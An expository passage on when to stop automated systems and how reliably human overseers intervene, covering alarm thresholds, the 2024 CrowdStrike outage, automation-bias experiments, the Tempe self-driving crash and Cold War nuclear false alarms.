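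Now suppose leaks occur on one day in 1,000. The detector catches 99% of them but also gives a false alarm on 1% of the other days. In 100,000 days there would be 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms would be real. The operator should still shut the plant down at every alarm.

The result depends heavily on H, the harm that stopping avoids, not the total harm from the leak. If the shutdown comes so late that it prevents only £5 million of harm, the threshold rises to about 9%, and stopping and continuing are nearly equally good choices. If stopping makes a real emergency worse, as it may have at Chernobyl, H is negative. Even certainty that the emergency is real doesn't justify that kind of stop, and the crew needs another way to make the system safe.

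The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If the plant's owner would bear only £2 million of the harm from a leak, the owner's threshold is 20%, so it would ignore alarms that the neighbours would want it to act on. A new system also has no record of 100,000 days, so p may be little better than a guess. The rule is still useful because it makes people state their guesses before an emergency, while they still have time to argue about them.

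### When nobody dares use the switch

The harm from a needless stop can grow over the years even if the switch stays the same. Suppose the chemical plant becomes the only supplier of chlorine for a city's drinking water after the reserve supplier closes. If a needless shutdown would now do £60 million of harm, the threshold for stopping rises from 1% to about 55%. An alarm with a 9% chance of being real no longer justifies stopping, even though the detector and the risk of a leak haven't changed.

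A similar concern influenced how fast the Chernobyl reactor could shut down. According to a design document that the Soviet commission quoted in the IAEA report, an abrupt shutdown was unacceptable where such a plant supplied a large share of a grid's electricity, so the designers chose a quick but controlled reduction in power.

Organizations usually come to depend on automated systems through sensible cost savings. Suppose 40 clerks each process 100 insurance claims a day, and a computer system replaces them. Ten years later the company handles 20,000 claims a day and has only five clerks who remember the old method. They could process 500 claims a day, or 2.5% of the work. The company can still switch the system off, but doing so for one day would leave 19,500 claims unprocessed.

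Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can hand decisions to a machine and still keep control if they retain the right to decide and a way to replace the machine. Their paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how often people lose those options. Substitutes can make a large difference. When Anthropic withdrew two AI models in June 2026, it argued that other public models offered comparable capability. Water is harder to replace. Perez notes that a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026, so a country can lose such a supply suddenly even without a computer fault.

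### Keeping a way back

The surest way to preserve the old method is to keep using it. In parallel running, the old system does the real work while staff compare its results with the new one's. This can cost nearly twice as much as running one system, so managers are tempted to end it as soon as the new system looks reliable. They should first check that the old system doesn't depend on the new one, for example by taking its data from the same database.

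After the changeover, a fallback doesn't have to handle the full workload. If 5% of the insurance claims are urgent, the company needs ten clerks to process them by hand, provided someone can identify the urgent ones without the computer. But the clerks have to stay in practice. London's ambulance controllers were still used to working on paper when they went back to it in 1992.

The London Underground shows how quickly an organisation can lose such preparation. Eyles (2015), writing for the rail regulator, recorded all six recommendations from Holland Park as "Implemented". One called for a review of the alarm's design, and RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* shows that London Underground carried out the review and proposed no further action. Railway Gazette reports that trainers used the incident as an example for some years, then dropped it from the syllabus.

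In May 2023, smoke alarmed passengers on a train that had stopped partly in the tunnel at Clapham Common, and about 100 of them let themselves out. In *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024), RAIB found that staff lacked the procedures and training to manage passengers whose behaviour could escalate quickly. It listed the failure to retain the lessons of Holland Park only as a possible factor, so better training might not have prevented this evacuation.

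Operators should also agree on the conditions for restarting a system before they need to stop it. Otherwise they will negotiate the conditions while losing money, and people may hesitate to stop a system if they can't tell how it will restart. When the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents, it set no date for the aircraft's return. Airlines could resume flights once they had modified the battery system by an approved method, even if the accident investigation was unfinished. Boeing developed the modification and the FAA approved it only after the grounding, but an operator can decide in advance what kind of evidence it will require and who will judge it.

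### The CrowdStrike update

Software companies can also limit the damage from a bad change by releasing it to a few machines first or by rolling back to the previous version. Rollback works only if the previous version is sound, which it wasn't at Knight Capital, and if the affected machines can still receive it.

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that detects attacks on computers. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a small file describing a new kind of attack. The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory it shouldn't have used, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike hadn't caught the mismatch in testing because earlier files accepted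 any value in the 21st place, and the tool that checked new files was written as if Falcon supplied all 21.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate, an average of about 109,000 a minute. At that rate, withdrawing it after ten minutes would still have left about a million machines crashed.

The withdrawal protected machines that hadn't yet received the file, but many of the others kept crashing on restart before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted machines often also needed a recovery key. If half of the 8.5 million machines needed 15 minutes each, the repairs would have taken about a million hours of work. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike reported that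 about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

Customers could already delay new versions of the Falcon program, but they couldn't delay these small files. CrowdStrike sent them to everyone quickly because a delay would leave customers exposed to new attacks. But the company had treated the files as less risky than program updates, even though both could crash the same machines.

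In August 2024 CrowdStrike said it had corrected the mismatch, added a check to stop Falcon from reading beyond the supplied information, and expanded its testing. It began releasing the files in stages and gave customers more control over when to accept them. It also hired two outside companies to review its code. A year later it reported that Falcon could detect repeated crashes and switch itself into a safe mode. Microsoft introduced a tool that can repair Windows machines remotely when they fail to start.

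These reports come from the companies themselves, and they describe new safeguards but don't show how well they would handle another bad file. Staged release would very probably have limited the July failure, because the crashes began almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed and waited an hour, it would have had about 85,000 machines to repair.

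Staging is much less likely to catch rare faults. By the rule of three, a fault that caused no crashes in a day on 10,000 machines could still crash about 2,550 of 8.5 million machines every day after full release. Self-repair matters more for such faults, since the company may not discover them until the update is on every machine.

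## Can a human overseer be relied on to intervene?

When designers can't foresee every fault, they often keep a person on watch to step in. A person can notice things that no sensor reports to the program, such as smoke or a colleague's doubts, and can try something that no procedure covers. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few of the usual safeguards, such as training and procedures, would work without this ability to adapt. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly judged a 1983 warning of American missiles to be false. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, points out that an officer who trusted the equipment might have reported an attack. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

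A person on watch can prevent an accident only if he notices the fault, trusts his own evidence over the machine's, and acts in time.

### What automation takes away

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

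Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with few adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots and corrects repeatedly, and then can't tell whether the process is unstable because of a fault or because of his own corrections. An operator who steps in for an automated system also has to do so when the plant is behaving abnormally, so he needs more skill than one who runs it by hand every day. He gets about 50 chances a year to practise if the machine needs help once a week, but may get only three or four in his whole career if it needs help once in ten years.

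The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone who has to respond to a sudden alarm doesn't have time to do that.

Bainbridge also cites research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Managers can make operators write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The machine's controls may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

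She also argued that if a company installed a computer because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person, an operator can't check each decision as it happens. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

### What the experiments found

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 on how people use an imperfect automated aid, which Skitka describes in detail in a report to NASA, in *Automation*. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce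 six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Researchers call both kinds of mistake automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses when it worked and losing about 6 when it failed. Each failure therefore lost about as many correct responses as four correct prompts gained. The aid was right about seven times for every failure, so it was worth having if all mistakes mattered equally. If a mistake during a failure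 did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the aid would have needed to be right about 40 times for every failure to be worth having.

The students thought the aid was right only about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, so blind faith doesn't fully explain the results. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task followed more wrong instructions. But they reported this feeling after the experiment, so relying on the aid may have caused it.

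Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, the pilots said that a computer message alone wasn't enough to justify shutting down an engine. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who ran these flights, also found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected evidence that had not been there.

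People also tend to perform worse after an automated system fails if it had been doing more of the task. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when people had to take over after a failure. Performance after a failure was most likely to suffer when automation went beyond helping people understand a situation to selecting a response.

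Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, tested performance after a failure, and it found no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, more automation improved the operators' awareness of what was happening. Results from students who have practised for a few hours may therefore be a poor guide to how trained operators perform. The objection applies less to the false fire warning, which misled professional pilots.

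In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the study is weak evidence of how often officers would make this mistake. But it suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make an overseer too trusting.

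There is less evidence about people who supervise AI agents. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary, applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who watch agents do their former jobs, but it includes no measurements. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of how people use its programming agent, found that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The figures don't show how many harmful actions they missed, or whether they interrupted in time.

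### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. People often cite the shootdown as a case of automation bias. According to Kania, the ship's Aegis radar and fire-control system wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter, and the crew trusted the system too much to question it.

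The Navy's own investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One operator had also linked the airliner to a military signal that probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The displays didn't directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare altitude readings during a battle. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. If the investigators were right, he needed to trust the computer's data more and his crew's reports less, so the case is better evidence of the effects of stress and poor displays than of automation bias.

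The Patriot shootdowns fit the usual account better. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as a missile attacking the battery's radar. The crew received no friendly identification signal from the aircraft and had about a minute to decide. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

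The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. If a battery's computer had misclassified only one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would still have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time.

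The Patriot crew also had a strong reason to fire, since a real missile could have killed them within seconds. Telling them to be more sceptical would have reduced the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft but increased the risk of failing to stop a real missile. A working identification signal, or a connection to a headquarters with a wider view of the airspace, could have reduced both risks.

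### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the seconds before the crash.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. The car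 began to slow and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and looked up about a second before the crash. The alert came too late for even an attentive driver to react, although such a driver might have seen Herzberg without it.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the company's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system, but the results are plausible because the system can brake while the driver is looking at a phone. Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months before the crash, and its managers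 rarely checked the videos of drivers at work.

Research on ordinary drivers is less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

### The button at Davis station

Bainbridge's operators had the difficult job of taking over a complex process or disagreeing with a computer, but a simple stop button can also go unused. When Steven McCluskey's shirt tightened around his throat on an escalator near Boston in February 2026, people only had to press a marked red button to stop it.

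Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people passed the man who fell at Davis station before someone called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after his fall. Perez notes that two riders briefly pulled at him, so indifference doesn't explain everything. Perez also cites a study of security videos in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. The riders at Davis may not have seen the stop button or known that they were allowed to press it. Investigators would have to interview them to find out.

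WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that in the July accident at the same station, the rider just ahead of the woman when she fell pressed the stop button. That rider's closeness may have made it easier to act. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises people to look for the stop buttons as they approach an escalator. This is sensible, since someone who has already found the button won't have to search for it in an emergency.

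### Who takes the blame

Governments often require a person to review an algorithm's decisions about matters such as welfare payments or bail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some let officials reject the algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could provide the oversight these policies required. He argued that the policies might even do harm, because an agency could justify adopting a faulty algorithm by pointing to the human reviewer.

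The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a related problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human may absorb the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The Tempe case fits this description in part. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had some control, since she could have watched the road and braked, but she had no say in Uber's decisions to disable the Volvo's emergency braking, delay the software's response and remove the second crew member. The safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed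 Uber's inadequate safety management among the contributing factors.

Green proposed that before agencies use an algorithm, they should have to show that people can oversee it as the agency intends. Human oversight would then need evidence that it works, as any other safety device does.

### What makes intervention more likely

Skitka's second experiment tested several common remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference. Neither did telling students that they must check the aid's instructions, or displaying the word "Verify" with each one. Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. However, this training didn't reduce the number of events they missed when the aid was silent.

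Even the better-trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The weakest safety integrity level for an automatic protection system allows it to fail in at most 10% of emergencies. Trained operators might do much better than students, but a company that counts on this should measure their performance.

Practice should help operators keep the skills that Bainbridge thought automation erodes. She suggested letting them run the plant by hand for part of each shift or, if that was impossible, training them on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Staging extra failures in the real system would keep people alert, but Bainbridge warned that they might then stop trusting it. Skitka's results suggest that a little distrust is useful, since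 students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them.

Alarms can also show the evidence behind them, but studies have found mixed results on whether this helps. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was correct. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance in a maze-solving task when they made the answer easier to check. An "engine fire" alarm that also shows the engine's temperature gives the pilot something to check the warning against, whereas one that only gives a confident reason may just be more persuasive.

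Managers can also make sure that nobody is punished for stopping a system over a false alarm. This removes an obvious reason to hesitate, but the evidence for it comes mainly from observing organisations such as aircraft carriers, where many other practices also contribute to safety. Permission alone is not enough. Pilots have the authority to abandon an unstable landing approach but rarely do so, and anyone at Davis station could have stopped the escalator. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their decisions had no significant effect either, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

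The best evidence favours having the machine stop automatically and calling a person afterwards. In a 2017 study of American cars, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that forward collision warnings alone reduced rates of running into the vehicle ahead by 27%, while warnings combined with automatic braking reduced them by 50%. The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from not having to wait for the driver.

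Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping was simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. People can do more about slower failures, especially if the machine can hold the process steady for several minutes while they work out what has gone wrong. She thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure.

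## What happened when nuclear warning systems were wrong?

Bainbridge thought people needed time to solve problems well, but officers who watch for nuclear missiles have almost none. A missile fired from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine could have arrived much sooner. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. As Odom (1979) wrote that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a radar had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land in the sea off Oregon. The object was an old rocket about to fall out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call left him wondering how to use the "remaining four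 or five minutes".

### From the sensor to the president

The American warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and radars to detect the missile itself some minutes later. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, call this pairing an important cross-check, because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects.

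The data went to NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers sent their results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's main and reserve command centres. Some sensors also reported directly to all these posts.

Officers assessed warnings in conference calls at three levels. In the 18 months to June 1980, they held 3,703 routine calls at the lowest level and another 147, roughly one every four days, about detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater counted four calls at the second level, a "threat assessment conference" with more senior commanders. Nobody had ever convened the third, which would have included the president.

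### The moon over Greenland

In October 1960 a missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported an attack only days after it entered service. It had detected the moon rising.

A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. A pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the moon and back, but only about 0.03 seconds to travel to a missile 3,000 miles away and back. The radar sent out more pulses before the moon's echo arrived, so the equipment could mistake a late echo of an old pulse for a prompt echo of a new one.

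The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that staff quickly understood the report was false, but doesn't give a time. In the best-known account, NORAD's deputy commander asked where Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. That was a good reason to doubt the radar, but it would not have applied after Khrushchev went home the following week. Engineers changed the equipment to reject echoes from the moon.

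### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario appeared on NORAD's screens as a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines alone. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received satellite and radar data directly, noticed that it showed no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the incident in a memo to President Carter, which reached the president's staff with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

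The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from a different moment. Eight minutes of checking would leave 22 minutes if a missile were half an hour away, but only two if it came from a submarine and needed ten minutes to arrive.

Popular accounts describe a larger military response than Brown did. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019) says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but he admitted to mistakes: NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's flying command post had taken off without him.

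According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's computers when it "inexplicably" reached the live display. The U.S. Space Force says the plan was to run the test on an off-line backup system. Newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape were too simple. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote that tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and he still didn't know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

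NORAD had seen the danger beforehand and asked for a separate computer for testing, but its request was refused for lack of money. That year it had begun relying on a computer system known as 427M to warn of nuclear attack, though the system was still being developed. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, shows that 427M was not due to reach even "initial operational capability" until November 1981, five years late.

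### The 46-cent chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any missile. SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display also showed submarine-launched missiles.

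To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip had begun to change some of the zeros to twos at random. The chip was in the equipment that sent out messages, not in the computers that analysed the sensor data, so NORAD's own screens looked normal and its staff couldn't see what they were sending.

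Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the warning was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident formally and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Under the normal procedure for such a conference, the Pacific Command's flying command post prepared for take-off. It took off after NORAD confirmed there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours.

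NORAD spent the next three days trying to reproduce the error. It succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail in further tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside this.

One famous story from this period is hard to date. Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the 2s in the missile counts fit June, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November. He may have combined two incidents.

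### Petrov's decision

The Soviet Union put Oko, its first network of warning satellites, on duty in 1982, although its engineers knew the system still had faults. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more, and rated the warning at its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

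In interviews years later, Petrov said he made up his mind in about five minutes. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He was an engineer and knew the system was unfinished, and the operators checking the satellite images couldn't see a rocket. Soviet ground radars couldn't yet confirm or rule out an attack, because any missiles would have stayed below their horizon for several more minutes. By his account, he was certain only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhausts.

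Petrov had reasons to believe the warning too. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. A speech by the KGB's chairman, published by the National Security Archive (2018), shows that from 1981 the agency's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. An officer might therefore have expected more sympathy for passing on a false warning than for dismissing a real one.

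Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it, and the decision to launch belonged to people far above him, so The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) overstates his role when it says that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching their missiles. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a warning from one system could never have been enough to trigger a launch. But Russia would probably have said this whether or not it was true, and Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied both countries' command systems, thought that leaders with minutes to decide might well have retaliated if Petrov had called the attack real. Petrov removed one serious danger, but nobody can say how likely a war would have been without him.

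### What the investigations changed

Hart and Goldwater found that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had corrected the machine error. But staff had seemed confused while searching for the source of the false data, and the senators wondered whether they could have dealt with a real attack that began at that moment.

They also complained that the military had to buy its warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, which guaranteed delay. GAO looked into this and disagreed, because buying the equipment had taken 34 months, as planned, and the long delay came afterwards. GAO blamed divided management, with eight contractors answering to four Air Force offices, only one of which was at NORAD. It also blamed a 1970 decision to make NORAD use standard military computers, which weren't designed to process data as it arrived. Because these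 computers lacked capacity, NORAD had indefinitely postponed 49 requirements of the warning system.

The military made several changes:

- NORAD got its separate test centre, at a cost of $16 million.
- The messages that checked the lines no longer looked like attack warnings.
- A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending, and new software checked outgoing messages for errors.
- SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bomber crews.

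These were sensible repairs to known faults, but new faults kept appearing. In March 1980, between the two famous alarms, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) explained to Brown what had happened during tests of a radar not yet in service. Five years later Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that false events had not stopped. NORAD and the other command centres still processed data differently, so they could reach different conclusions from the same information. The Defense Department had promised new computers by 1987 but now expected them in 1992 at the earliest.

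Bowsher also reported that in the late 1970s, the warning system usually lost electricity for five or six minutes when commercial power to Cheyenne Mountain failed. In November 1979, officers needed about that long to establish that there was no attack.

### Borning's argument against launching on warning

Some nuclear planners wanted to be able to fire missiles before an enemy's warheads landed, relying only on the warning system to detect the attack. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argued against this in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). He accepted that spare equipment can protect against a broken chip, but argued that it can't protect against a design oversight, such as failing to account for the moon. Simulations can't replace the realistic test that Parnas found impossible for missile defence, because they include only what their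 designers thought of. Staff had caught the earlier errors in peacetime, when they had good reason to expect a mistake. In a crisis they would have less reason to doubt a warning and might have less time to check it. Borning concluded that no existing or foreseeable computer system was dependable enough to justify launching on its warning alone.

The number of false alarms supports him. American officers were assessing about 98 possible threats a year in 1979–80. Suppose the real chance of a Soviet attack was 1% a year, and the checks together wrongly confirmed one false threat in 10,000. A false confirmation would then happen about once a century, as often as a real attack, so a confirmed warning to the president would have only an even chance of being true. No one could show from experience that the checks were this good, because by the rule of three that would take about 30,000 false threats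 with no wrong confirmation, or about 300 years' worth.

Supporters of launching on warning feared that an enemy who expected the United States to wait could destroy American land-based missiles and command posts first. That is a serious argument about deterrence, but it doesn't make the warning more reliable. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, which gave a president a reason to wait. According to the National Security Archive, Blair thought that once planners adopted the option of launching under attack in the late 1970s, they weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was really under way.

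Borning also worried that the two countries' warning systems could set each other off. If SAC's crews started their engines because of a faulty chip, Soviet officers might see preparations for an attack and alert their own forces, making the original warning look more believable. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviets had a point, and complained privately of complacency about false alerts.

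### Engineering, organisation or luck?

Leveson credits conservative engineering for the fact that the false alarms did no harm and no bombs detonated accidentally. She adds that engineers kept software out of critical functions. That explains why the bombs were safe better than it explains how the false alarms were handled, because NORAD's warning system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions by 1981. The most valuable conservative design choice in the 1979 and 1980 false alarms was probably the direct line from the sensors to the command posts, which bypassed NORAD's computers.

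For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched American military records for accidents and near-accidents. He found more than he would have expected if the high-reliability researchers were right, and he thought Perrow's theory explained them better. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators in New Jersey using a radar that the Air Force had hurriedly turned towards Cuba reported a missile heading from there to Florida. It was a false alarm, caused when someone ran a test tape of a missile launch just as a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979, NORAD again mistook a simulation for a real attack.

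Sagan's most disturbing examples are safeguards that created new dangers. SAC kept a nuclear-armed B-52 flying near Thule so that, if the radar station there went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 a fire broke out on board, the crew bailed out and the bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the station, NORAD would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as it would have expected to in an attack.

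Leveson cites the same crash to support her case, because the conventional explosives in the bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. She and Sagan can both be right, since the bombs' designers had planned for a crash but the people who arranged the flights had apparently not considered how one would look to warning staff in Colorado.

Others give more weight to luck. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, later said that luck had prevented a nuclear war. His claim is hard to test, but the records show some fortunate details. The faulty chip of June 1980 sent different numbers to different command posts, which exposed the error. If it had sent every post the same believable numbers, officers would have had only the sensor data to show that there was no attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one briefly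 seemed to threaten North America. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that its possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, officers checking the sensors would have found real missiles in flight.

### What 80 quiet years can prove

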